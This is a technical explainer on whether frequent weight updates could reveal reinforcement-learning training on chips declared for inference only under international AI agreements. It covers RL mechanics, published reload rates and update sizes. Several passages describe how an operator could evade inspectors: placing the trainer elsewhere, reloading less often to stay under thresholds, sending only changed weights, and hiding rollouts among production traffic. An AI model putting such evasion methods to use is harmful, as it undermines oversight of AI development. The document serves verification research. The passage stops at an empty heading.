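# Frequent weight updates as a sign of reinforcement learning on inference clusters

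## What is an inference-only allocation, and how does reinforcement learning fit inside one?

An inference-only allocation is computing hardware that a company or state may use to run AI models but not to train them. Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on that distinction, because it would let countries keep their existing AI services while the development of more capable systems slows or stops. Under such an agreement, an operator runs the hardware and an inspector checks what the operator uses it for.

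An inference-only allocation is a set of AI chips, perhaps a few thousand, that a state receives on the condition that it only runs models on them. The operator declares that all the text the chips produce goes to users. An inspector checking whether the cluster is training a model may not read that text, because it contains private conversations and trade secrets. Older methods of large-scale training cause heavy traffic between machines, which an inspector could notice from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the answers that scored well, is harder to detect. Much of the computing, often most of it, goes into producing the answers, which a serving cluster does anyway. One difference is that the machines producing the answers must keep receiving new versions of the model, while ordinary serving mostly runs a fixed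 one. Frequent updates could therefore be a sign of training, though how strong a sign remains to be established.

### Training, inference and the traffic between machines

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Inference means running the model without changing its weights. The model takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect some measure of error or success. These values form the gradient, which the software uses to adjust all the weights slightly. Each such update of the weights is called an optimizer step. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of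 text.

Large pretraining runs spread many copies of the model over many machines, and each copy processes different text. The copies have to pool their gradients at every step, or their weights would diverge. Copies that serve users have no gradients to pool. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The gradient has one number per weight, so at two bytes per number it is 1.342 terabytes, which each copy must send and receive at every step. With a step every ten seconds, that is roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to users would need to pass on only about 1.4 million bytes per second, because text is small. The paper also reports measurements from a test cluster of two machines with two chips each, where traffic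 between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already suggested using this gap to restrict training physically. An operator might run 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a slow link to everything else, with enough bandwidth for text but far too little for gradients. They consider such interconnect limits more promising than most outside measurements, since a single chip does the same basic arithmetic in training as in inference. Training methods that communicate less would weaken the restriction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method, DiLoCo, in which machines train separately for hundreds of steps before averaging their results. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes,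 but the remaining bursts were still far larger than inference traffic. They worry more about reinforcement learning, which combines a great deal of inference with a small amount of conventional training, and they leave open whether the limits would stop it.

### Agreements that permit inference and restrict training

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23, and require approval and monitoring for anything above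 10^22. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would come under continuous verification. Inspectors could cap the bandwidth between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, and chips whose use they could not verify would have to stay switched off.

The drafters have two reasons for allowing inference. First, people have legitimate uses for services such as ChatGPT, and as of August 2025 existing models did not seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. Second, letting countries keep using their chips under supervision gives them a reason to join that they would lack if the treaty required them to destroy the chips. The drafters accept that an agreement would have to control inference as well once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research.

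Their definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so an operator who runs it on chips declared for serving could break the treaty. By their estimate, 16 H100s working efficiently reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. At the same rate, 1,600 of them would pass the limit of 10^23 for existing models in about 18 hours. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because producing text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, but an inspector would probably still have only days or weeks to notice.

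A milder version of the idea concerns exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless buyers as well as military ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if inspectors could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, sellers could earn more while governments kept the security benefits they now seek through broad bans. The cluster in the opening example would be sold on the condition that it is used only for inference.

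Published reports are fairly hopeful that the condition could be enforced. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing between training and inference as something inspectors could verify now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, expects verified rules for data centres to be possible within a few years, given serious effort and special hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is more guarded and stresses that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a claim to be doing only inference needs checking. The hopeful view fits pretraining much better than it fits reinforcement learning. Inspectors could instead check which model ran, rather than what it ran for. The operator would register approved weights in advance, and the inspector would re-run a sample of requests to confirm that those weights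 produced the recorded outputs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats this as a separate goal from distinguishing inference from training.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token or action. A rollout is one answer, or one sequence of actions, that the policy generates for scoring. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which researchers trained a 235-billion-weight model to multiply four-digit numbers.

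A cycle starts with a batch of prompts, in this experiment 32 multiplication problems. The rollout workers, which are the machines that generate text, then answer each problem many times with the current weights, here 32 times each for a total of 1,024 rollouts per batch. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. When the policy is an agent that uses tools, a rollout can include many rounds of action and result, and the workers spend part of the time waiting for the tools.

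The next step is to give each rollout a score, called the reward. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the correct one, and for code, it can run tests. Where no such check exists, the score comes from a second model or human preferences. The trainer, meaning the machines that compute changes to the weights, then turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected.

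A widespread method for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. It judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the prompt "What is 27 × 14?" and four rollouts, of which only the first gives the correct answer, 378. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

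| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 368 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 388 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 351 | 0 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. With either convention, the optimizer step makes the tokens of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero, and the group would have provided no training signal despite using its full share of generation compute.

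In a weight reload, the trainer applies the optimizer step and sends the new weights to the rollout workers. In the multiplication experiment, this happened after every optimizer step and briefly paused generation; other systems reload on other schedules. Reloads matter because the update is derived on the assumption that the rollouts came from the policy in training, or from one close to it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, an operator who speeds up a chatbot only has to check that it got faster, but one who speeds up reinforcement learning must also check that the generating policy is still the one the trainer is updating.

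### How much of the work is generation

Rollouts usually account for most of a reinforcement learning training step. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements that put them at roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, more than 90 percent of the step's time. Hu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, which has used their system on thousands of chips, report 50 to 80 percent in *DORA* (2026). *BatchGen* (2026) reports 60 to 80 percent, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 percent of computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens.

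The share of time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. In their own test, Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 percent with fairly short production-style responses and 58 percent on a variant with longer reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the widest spread, within a single project. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37 percent of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 23 percent for one with 30 billion. In the second stage, the answers were much longer, averaging about 3,700 tokens for the larger model, and the shares rose to 80.8 and 86.6 percent respectively. The claim that reinforcement learning is mostly inference therefore holds for training on long reasoning, the kind that has improved recent models most, but can fail for short answers.

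These are shares of time. When separate chips generate rollouts and train side by side, the split of the hardware is a more informative measure. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 24 chips, with 16 generating rollouts and 8 training. Neither measure gives the share of operations, which is the unit of the treaty limits above. The speed at which a chip can read its memory limits generation, as *SortedRL* notes, so an hour of generation contains fewer operations than an hour of training. Rollouts therefore make up a smaller share of the operations than of the hours.

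### Where the trainer sits

The trainer and the rollout workers can be in different buildings. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 106 billion weights on up to 512 chips, with the trainer and the rollout workers on separate sets of chips. A small coordinating program collects finished rollouts, passes them to the trainer and relays new weights back to the workers. The rollout workers are ordinary servers running vLLM, an open-source program that companies also use to serve customers. The team added a command called "update_weights" that loads the latest policy. The servers exchange no data with each other, so a cap on traffic between them would hardly affect the generation itself. According to the paper, the pool of servers can extend across several clusters.

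An inspector therefore has to consider two cases, which leave different signs. In the whole-cycle case, the operator runs everything, including the trainer, inside the allocation. In the rollout-only case, the allocation holds only the rollout workers, and the trainer is elsewhere, in another country, an undeclared building, or a facility licensed for training.

Running the whole cycle inside the allocation leaves more evidence to find. The trainer holds gradients and other working data in memory that serving doesn't need, and if it spans several machines, they exchange gradients as in pretraining. A trainer that fits on one machine avoids that exchange. The Instella-MoE run trained on eight chips, the equivalent of one of its three machines, so its gradients may never have crossed a cable between machines, though the new weights had to reach the sixteen chips that generated rollouts. The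 same chips can also alternate between training and generation. *CantoneseLLM v2* seems to describe this arrangement, since it reports time spent waking the inference engine and transferring weights before each round of generation, which took 15 percent of the first stage for the smaller model and 5 percent for the larger. New weights then move within the allocation, so an inspector who watches only its outer connection would not see the transfers.

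In the rollout-only case, no chip in the allocation computes gradients or weight updates. Prompts come in and text goes out, as in serving. The text may come with extra data, because the trainer needs the probability that the policy gave each token and, for some models, a record of which parts of the network processed it. New weights must come from outside, across a boundary that the inspector can monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model even once before ordinary serving exceeded their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. They suggest exempting rare bursts or having a trusted server check incoming weights. Repeated reloads would be hard to cover with an exemption for rare bursts.

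The rollout-only case also affects how an inference-only condition should be worded. The MIRI treaty defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's weights, and rollouts are plainly part of that process. A contract that forbids only training "on these chips" is weaker, because an operator could truthfully say that the chips only ran a model. An inference-only condition would need to forbid generating rollouts for a trainer elsewhere.

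### Signatures and false alarms

A signature is a measurable pattern that is more common under reinforcement learning than under ordinary serving. Frequent weight reloads are a candidate. The quality of a test based on a signature depends on its detection rate (the share of allocations running reinforcement learning that it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of ordinary serving allocations that it flags). A stricter threshold, such as ten reloads a day instead of two, lowers the false alarm rate but usually lowers the detection rate too.

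The false alarm rate matters because inference-only allocations will probably far outnumber those that run reinforcement learning. If 1,000 allocations only serve users and 10 run reinforcement learning, a test with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would flag 9 of the 10, but also 50 of the 1,000, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag only one of the 1,000, and 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. For a test based on weight reloads, the false alarm rate depends on how often companies that only serve a model replace it, adjust it or restart the machines it runs on.

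## Why does reinforcement learning reload weights, and how often?

Reinforcement learning systems reload weights to keep rollouts close to what the model in training would produce. A trainer can correct for rollouts from an older version of the model, but the correction becomes noisier as the two versions diverge. In most published training runs, rollout workers receive new weights every few minutes to every half hour.

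### Why the answers should come from the current model

The goal of training is to raise the model's average reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)

where θ stands for the weights, y runs over all possible answers to a prompt, π_θ(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer. A change in the weights alters the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is

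∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

The last expression is the policy gradient. Each term is weighted by π_θ(y), so the sum is an average over the current model's answers. There are too many possible texts to add up, so the trainer estimates the average from a sample of a few hundred or thousand answers, called rollouts. In practice it uses the advantage in place of R(y) to make the estimate less noisy. An optimizer step changes the probabilities, so the rollouts already collected are no longer a sample from the current model's distribution.

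Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem using either method A, which always works, or method B, which never does. An older version used A in 20% of its answers, and the current version uses it in 80%. The older version's answers therefore have an average reward of 0.2, while the current version's average is 0.8. A trainer that treated the old answers as current would keep training the model strongly away from B, although the model has mostly stopped using it. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real training. Consecutive gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions when the rollouts were fresh, but lined up when the rollouts were old. This alignment came before training collapsed and probably helped cause the collapse.

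The usual remedy is to weight each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for method A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for method B. The 20 answers that used A then count as 80, and the average comes out at the correct 0.8. But the estimate now depends mostly on those 20 answers, so it varies more by chance. If the old model had never tried A, reweighting could not have added it to the sample.

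### The importance ratio and the clipping rule

The quotient of the two probabilities is the importance ratio, r. For language models the trainer computes it separately for each token. GRPO takes its update rule from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any one token can move the weights. For a token with ratio r in a rollout with advantage A, the trainer tries to increase

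min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" replaces r by the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The rollouts for "What is 27 × 14?" had an advantage of +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Four tokens from such rollouts might look like this:

| Token from | Old probability | Current probability | r | r·A | Clipped r·A | Value used |
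|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct answer | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| correct answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | −29.0 | −0.70 | −29.0 |

The first token lies within the range, so the trainer keeps raising its probability. The second is already 1.5 times as probable as it was. The value used no longer depends on r, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. The same happens to the third, whose probability has already halved. The limit doesn't apply to the fourth, because the rule takes the smaller of two negative numbers, and the token produces a very large gradient. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, identified this gap as a major cause of unstable training, especially with larger models. They added a ceiling of 4 on the ratio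 for negative advantages. The value for the fourth token then stops at −2.32, and the token no longer affects the weights.

Ratios differ from 1 even with fresh rollouts, because trainers often divide a batch into several optimizer steps, and the weights have already changed by the second. Old rollouts start with ratios further from 1, so more of their tokens fall outside the clipping range from the beginning, and part of the computing used to generate them is wasted. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, also note that the ordinary rule keeps the new policy close to the older, worse one that generated the answers. Their version still reweights for age but centres the clipping range on the weights just before the current training step. With that change, lags of up to eight training steps had little effect on final scores in their tests.

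### Synchronous training

The simplest design keeps rollouts fresh by making the trainer and the rollout workers wait for each other. *SAIL* (2026) describes a scientific agent trained this way. At the start of each round, the trainer sends its weights to the rollout workers, which hold them fixed while they complete a batch of tasks. The trainer computes the update only after the batch is complete, so no answer is in progress when the workers load the new weights for the next round.

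The reload also makes the key-value cache, or KV cache, useless, because its contents depend on the weights. This cache holds intermediate attention results for every token so far, so the inference engine doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In synchronous training the loss is small, since only the cached results for prompts that will come up again could be worth keeping.

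*When Shards Fly* (2026) describes the usual reload as a pause in which the trainer stops optimizing and the workers stop generating while the new weights overwrite the old ones in memory. The pause lasts until the slowest worker finishes.

A synchronous system reloads weights once per batch, which may span several optimizer steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call the number of optimizer steps between reloads S. When S = 1, training is fully on-policy, meaning every rollout comes from the current weights. When S = 8, the first optimizer step uses fresh rollouts and the last uses rollouts seven steps old.

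The design's weakness is that it leaves hardware idle, because workers that finish short answers early have to wait for the longest one. *WAR* (2026) explains that this wait is needed for every rollout to come from the latest model. The conference slides for *AReaL* give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. The whole batch then takes two hours, so reloads are two hours apart.

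### Asynchronous training with a bounded lag

Asynchronous systems let the trainer and the rollout workers run at the same time. In the mildest form, the workers generate the next batch with the previous weights while the trainer processes the current batch, so the rollouts are one batch behind. In the INTELLECT-2 run, which trained a model with 32 billion weights on volunteers' machines around the world, the rollouts were two batches behind because the weights took so long to distribute. The trainer made eight optimizer steps per batch, so the lag was at least 16 optimizer steps. Published lags are hard to compare because some are measured in optimizer steps and others in batches.

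A more flexible form sets only an upper limit. If v is the version number of a set of weights, the condition is

v(trainer) − v(rollout) ≤ K

With K = 3 and a trainer at version 12, rollouts from versions 9 to 12 are acceptable. AReaL enforces its limit when a rollout starts. It starts another rollout only while ⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η, where N is the number of rollouts started so far, B is the number in a training batch, i is the trainer's version, η is the largest permitted lag, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 512, a trainer at version 10 and a limit of 4, it stops after 7,680 rollouts until the trainer completes another step. With η = 0, the system is synchronous.

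DORA, a system built at Meituan by Hu and colleagues, runs several versions of the model side by side. Each answer finishes on the version it started on, so a long answer can continue on old weights while new requests go to machines with the latest ones. Cached attention states stay valid, and when the system moves a half-finished answer to another machine with the same version, it moves the cache too. In one test, this reuse shortened the average rollout phase from 183 to 166 seconds. The system retires the oldest version only after the trainer has received all of that version's answers.

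Under this arrangement, the trainer still publishes new weights after every training step, but a machine still working on old answers can skip one or more versions. An inspector watching only one machine could therefore count fewer reloads than the whole system performs.

### Reloading in the middle of an answer

A third design, used by AReaL, interrupts all generation when new weights arrive. The system loads the weights, recomputes the caches by running the new model over the text written so far, and continues each answer from where it stopped. The first part of an answer may come from version 10 of the model and the rest from versions 11 and 12. Fu and colleagues prove that such a mixed answer is equivalent to one from some single policy, so the importance ratio still applies as long as the system records each token's probability when it generates the token. Compared with waiting for the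 longest answer, interruption raised generation throughput by 12 percent for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 17 percent for one with 7 billion.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used the same approach for its coding agent, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor compares its method to an earlier system, PipelineRL, and explains that agent rollouts can be very long, so reloading partway through means at least the later tokens come from newer weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a slightly more cautious variant. Loading new weights clears the cache, and a rollout can continue across a reload as long as no single step does.

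The lag of a patchwork answer is averaged over its tokens. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this average into the lag that builds up during generation and the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 wrote 600 tokens of an answer, version 11 wrote the other 400, and the trainer had reached version 13 when it used them. The average lag is (600 × 3 + 400 × 2)/1,000 = 2.6 versions, of which 0.6 arose during generation and 2 during the wait. More frequent reloads reduce only the lag from generation.

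The asynchronous design that interrupts workers makes them process long texts again at every reload. Hu and colleagues found DORA, the other design, 1.18 times as fast as an interrupting system they built for comparison. However, they ran that system on chips shared with the trainer, so the test did not isolate the effect of the interruptions. The difference also matters to an inspector, because interruption produces a reload on every machine, followed by a burst of recomputation, while DORA spreads its reloads out.

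### Shared and separate chips

Rollout workers that share chips with the trainer need new weights just as often as those on separate chips. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights usually stay within one machine when chips are shared, but often have to cross a network when they are separate. Asynchronous systems mostly use separate chips because training and rollouts run at the same time.

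When training and inference use separate chips, the trainer normally gathers the full weights and broadcasts them to every inference worker (vLLM, 2026). A broadcast needs a direct connection between the two groups of chips, but newer systems can work without one. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a design in which the trainer uploads its weight changes to shared cloud storage as soon as an optimizer step ends, and the inference engine downloads them when it is ready. In a real example of the rollout-only case, Composer 2 used such storage to supply weights to clusters in the United States and Europe that didn't have to connect to the training cluster.

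Rollouts can also run alongside ordinary serving. Fireworks AI, which ran inference for Composer 2, writes that it served training and production traffic from one pool of chips. The inference software behind the Laguna models also handles both customer requests and rollouts. In such a pool, only some machines would reload weights frequently, and an average over the whole cluster could hide their reloads.

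### Published intervals and durations

The time between reloads is separate from the time each reload takes. In INTELLECT-2, sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all nodes took 14 minutes on average, but the trainer needed 21 to 22 minutes for each batch. In the run with longer answers, collecting enough checked rollouts for the next batch took 29 minutes after a broadcast. The interval between reloads was therefore between 21 and 29 minutes, and the transfer ran in the background for much of that time.

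Fu and colleagues list the number of training steps and the total hours for four models. AReaL reloads weights after every training step, so dividing the hours by the steps gives the average time between reloads. The DORA figures follow from a test on 64 chips. In synchronous training, the rollout phase took 14.9 minutes, or 65 percent of a step, so a step lasted about 23 minutes. DORA shortened the step by a factor of 1.56.

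According to Cursor's report, the inference engine received new weights after every training step. The best source for the time between updates is a series of posts by Fireworks from May 2026, reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The posts describe sending one terabyte of weights to four clusters around the world every 5 to 10 minutes, apparently for this run, with each transfer taking less than a minute. Fireworks gives longer times for customers in general on its product page, where distribution across regions takes a few minutes and the swap in the chips' memory takes up to another minute.

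Three smaller sources show how short the interval can be. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that copying the weights of a 1.7-billion-weight model took 1.2 seconds per step, in experiments where 40 steps took about 4,500 seconds. Wei (2026), in a presentation at the National University of Singapore, compares a 45-second rollout phase with a transfer that takes 1.3 seconds on a fast data-centre network and 128 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. In *What Broke & Why*, transferring 27 gigabytes of weights over the link between two chips took 0.019 seconds, while the rollouts took about 11 seconds.

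Dividing the length of a day by the interval gives the expected number of reloads, assuming that training runs around the clock.

| Date | Source | Weights in the model | Interval | Duration of transfer | Reloads per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Fu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3.6 min | – | 405 |
| May 2025 | Fu and colleagues | 7 billion | 6.1 min | – | 236 |
| May 2025 | Fu and colleagues | 14 billion | 16.4 min | – | 88 |
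| May 2025 | Fu and colleagues | 32 billion | 31 min | – | 46 |
| May 2025 | Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | 21–29 min | 14 min | 50–69 |
| 2026 | Hu and colleagues, synchronous | 32 billion | 23 min | – | 63 |
| 2026 | Hu and colleagues, DORA | 32 billion | 15 min | – | 98 |
| May 2026 | Fireworks posts in PulseAugur | about 1 trillion | 5–10 min | under 1 min | 144–288 |
| Aug 2026 | Wei | – | 45 s or more | 1.3 s (fast network) | up to 1,920 |
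| Oct 2026 | *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | 1.7 billion | about 1.9 min | 1.2 s | about 770 |
| Nov 2026 | *What Broke &amp; Why* | 27 GB in total | 11 s or more | 0.019 s | up to 7,850 |

All of these set-ups would exceed a threshold of ten reloads a day, and even the slowest would reload more than 40 times. Model size alone doesn't determine the rate. The largest model has one of the shorter intervals between reloads among the full training runs, probably because Cursor could use far more hardware. None of the runs comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The closest to a frontier run is Composer 2, which started from an open model with about a trillion weights.

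Only second-hand reload times are available for two other well-known systems. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu and colleagues list 740 seconds (more than 12 minutes) for slime, an open-source training framework, and at most 20 seconds for the checkpoint engine of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both for models of about a terabyte. They took these numbers from other groups' public reports, and the conditions may have differed. A system that needed 740 seconds per reload could not match the pace of Composer 2 unless transfers overlapped.

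Many systems also pause during the transfer. *WeightBridge* (2026) lists the transfer methods of AReaL and three other frameworks as synchronous only, even though AReaL otherwise generates and trains at the same time. An inspector would need fine-grained measurements to see a pause of a second or two. On slow connections, pausing would waste so much time that operators have good reason to transfer weights in the background.

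An inspector may have less time to act than the daily rates imply, because a whole run can be short. AReaL's run with the 32-billion-weight model took 60 training steps and 31 hours to raise the model's score on a coding benchmark from 57.4 to 61.0. The 14-billion-weight model improved from 53.4 to 58.1 in 80 steps and 22 hours. An inspector who checked the weights once a week could miss an entire run of this kind.

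### What longer agent tasks change

Tasks that take an agent hours instead of minutes lower the reload rate, but how much depends on the training design and the amount of hardware. In synchronous training, each update waits for the slowest rollout, so a single two-hour task per batch limits the system to 12 reloads a day. DORA requires each answer to finish before the trainer is more than K versions ahead. If a task takes time D, the average interval between reloads must therefore be at least about D/K. For two-hour tasks and K = 8, that is 15 minutes, or at most 96 reloads a day. For day-long tasks and the same K, the maximum is about eight a day.

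Systems that reload in the middle of an answer escape this constraint, but they still need enough finished rollouts to fill a batch. If a cluster works on C rollouts at once, each takes time D on average, and a batch contains B of them, a batch is ready every B × D/C. With 2,048 rollouts per batch, 2,048 in progress and ten minutes for each, the interval is ten minutes and the trainer can publish 144 versions a day. If the tasks take two hours, the rate falls to 12 a day, and the operator would have to run 12 times as many rollouts at once to restore it. That is expensive but feasible, because the chip can work on other agents while one waits for a program to finish. Cursor's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of task environments per cluster, and Composer 2 kept its short interval despite long rollouts. At that pace, a two-hour rollout would span 12 to 24 reloads.

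An operator can also reload less often. On fast networks there is little reason to, since the transfer takes up a tiny share of each step, which partly explains why the published rates are so high. An operator trying to hide its training would have more reason to. Fu and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four training steps in their coding runs. Reloading after every fourth step would stay roughly within that limit and would reduce the 32-billion-weight run from 46 reloads a day to about 12. Reloading after every eighth step would reduce it to about six, below the threshold of ten.

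## How much data does a weight reload move?

A full reload moves as many bytes as the model occupies, from 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights to about 2 terabytes for one with a trillion. But after a typical optimizer step, around 99 percent of the values that the rollout workers use stay exactly the same. A trainer that sends only the changed values can make a reload roughly 16 to 130 times smaller, which weakens any test that looks for large transfers.

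### Full reloads

The size of a full reload is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Most reinforcement learning systems generate text with weights in bfloat16 (BF16), which takes two bytes per weight. Some use 8-bit formats (FP8), which take one byte.

| Weights in the model | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB |
| 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB |

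Real files differ a little, mostly because model names round the number of weights. INTELLECT-2 took up 62 gigabytes instead of 64. The terabyte that Fireworks sent per update was roughly one byte per weight.

The traffic into an allocation also depends on how many copies cross its boundary. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a weight-transfer system from NVIDIA and Aalto University, compares having every rollout machine download its own copy from cloud storage with having one machine receive the data and relay it to the others over local links. For a 247-gigabyte model and the eight rollout machines in the paper's tests, a full reload would bring nearly 2 terabytes across the boundary with cloud storage and 247 gigabytes with a relay.

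### Why consecutive versions are almost identical

A trainer usually keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer updates a precise 32-bit copy (FP32), and the model computes with a rounded BF16 copy. Rollout workers need only the rounded copy. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The rounded copy changes only when the precise weight crosses the midpoint between two neighbouring values. A weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by between 1/512 and 1/256 of its own size to reach the midpoint.

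Most optimizer steps are much smaller than that. Language model training almost always uses Adam or a close variant, which changes a weight by

Δw = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by η. A gradient a thousand times larger would produce the same step. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that no step can exceed 10η with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used training library, or about 1.4η with the settings that most language model developers use.

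At a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a step of that size reaches 1/256 of a weight only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95 to 98 percent of weights were larger than this, and the median magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.0100098, which BF16 can represent exactly, and every optimizer step adds 0.000003. The next BF16 value up is 0.0100708, and the midpoint between the two BF16 values is 0.0100403.

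| Optimizer step | Precise weight on the trainer | BF16 value on the rollout worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100098 | 0.0100098 |
| 1 | 0.0100128 | 0.0100098 |
| 5 | 0.0100248 | 0.0100098 |
| 10 | 0.0100398 | 0.0100098 |
| 11 | 0.0100428 | 0.0100708 |
| 12 | 0.0100458 | 0.0100708 |

The trainer has nothing to send for this weight during the first ten steps, while the precise copy accumulates the small changes. At step 11 the rounded value jumps by about twenty times the size of a single step, and it jumps again at step 31. Miahi and Belilovsky give a rougher estimate of 13 steps for a weight of 0.01, because they take the distance to the midpoint as 1/256 of the weight. By contrast, the rounded value of a 0.0001 weight would change at every step, because its BF16 neighbours are only 0.0000005 away.

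If all weights near 0.01 moved steadily in one direction, about 5 percent of their stored values would change at each step. The measured share is lower, partly because gradients often change sign from one batch to the next, so successive updates cancel.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the effect comes from rounding. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts on chips that also serve users. The paper attributes the effect to training rules that keep the new policy close to the old one, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu and colleagues adopt a theory by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that explains the effect by a combination of small steps, the structure of the pretrained model and rounding.

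The measurements suggest that rounding is the immediate reason most BF16 weights stay the same between versions. In one run, Hu and colleagues found that 99.5 percent of the higher-precision weights changed but only 0.6 percent of the BF16 values did, so most of the changes were too small to alter the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky left out the drift penalty and still found about 99 percent of values unchanged, so the penalty is not necessary for this effect.

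The learning rate matters more. A higher rate would make more values change, but in the same experiments rates above about 5 × 10^-6 made training unstable. Pretraining uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than reinforcement learning does, so the argument doesn't apply there. It may also fail for other optimizers, such as Muon, because the limit on step size is a property of Adam.

### How many values change

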